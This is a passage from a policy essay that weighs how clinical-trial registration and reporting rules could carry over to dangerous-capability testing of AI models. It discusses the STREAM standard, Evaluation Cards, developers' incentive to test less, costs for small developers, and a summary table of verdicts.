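Specific questions make evasive answers easier to spot, but they don't improve the test. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. That limitation is a good argument against turning the score into a safety rating, but a weaker one against requiring the details, because specialists need them to discover that a test is bad. Outsiders could see that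 OpenAI had used the easier form of the virology test because OpenAI's report stated the format.

Lawmakers could also avoid grades. *Evaluation Cards* gives no pass marks or rankings and shows readers which fields are empty, so companies have less reason to chase a score.

#### Testing less to report less

A more serious worry is that developers will run fewer tests if they must publish every verdict, since no approval process requires them to test.

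It would help to require a minimum set of tests and to make developers write "not tested" beside any listed danger they skipped. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biological risks, and neither Anthropic nor outsiders evaluated chemical ones. Someone reading only the biology results could easily miss that chemical risks weren't tested.

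A fixed list of required tests may leave out the most valuable one because nobody has thought to require it. To avoid discouraging such tests, lawmakers could ask developers to report only the subject, hours spent and verdict for exploratory work. They could also penalize developers for hiding a dangerous capability but not for finding one. Developers would still have their own reasons to test, because they need to know which safeguards to build and don't want to be surprised after release.

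These measures probably wouldn't remove the incentive completely. A company racing to release a model might still skip an optional test that could delay the release. Outside testers with access to the model are the best protection, because they can still test it when the developer chooses not to.

#### Cost to small developers

A large company can hire people to fill in forms, but a start-up may have to take engineers away from other work. SB 53 addresses this with a revenue threshold. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences.

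Comparing a model with humans can be expensive. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) lets the developer of a less advanced model show instead that the model scores below a stronger one on the same test. But STREAM warns that if the stronger model improves every year, the weaker one can become dangerous while still looking harmless in comparison. A fixed danger threshold would prevent this.

Software could do much of the remaining work. *Evaluation Cards* argues that manual forms duplicate effort and have rarely caught on, so its system extracts details from existing sources. Test software could record the model version, settings and number of runs automatically. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person at the company to save staff time when outsiders need access.

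An exemption based on revenue would cover a small company even if its model were as capable as the largest developers' models, and an attacker can do just as much damage with such a model. The duty to test should therefore depend on the model's capability, and a public body could run the most expensive tests for companies that cannot afford them.

### The verdicts

| Rule | Purpose | Main difficulty with AI | Verdict | AI version |
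|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before the start | Prevents choosing outcomes afterwards | Testing is exploratory | Needs changing | A broad entry at the start, then a full plan before the final runs |
| Unique identifier | Links plans, results and articles | Models change often | Carries over | A number for each test and each model version |
| Report on every study | Exposes missing results | Full results may help attackers | Carries over | A complete count, with a verdict for each test |
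| Fixed data fields | Makes omissions visible | Scores depend on testers' effort | Needs changing | Fields for elicitation, runs, thresholds and falsification conditions |
| Deposit of protocol and plan | Lets others compare the work with the plan | Plans may be dangerous and change hourly | Needs changing | Full plans and logs with an outside body; a redacted version in public |
| One-year deadline | Stops sponsors from delaying bad news | Results date quickly | Fails | Results by release day, then regular updates |
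| Table of harms | Reveals side effects | Most tests have no participants | Needs changing | All unauthorised actions, with details of the search |
| Dated history | Reveals later changes | Documents lag behind models | Carries over | Permanent old versions and more frequent checks |
| Truthfulness and penalties | Makes the record reliable | No regulator routinely sees the evidence | Carries over | A strict standard for facts, a good-faith standard for judgements, and larger fines |
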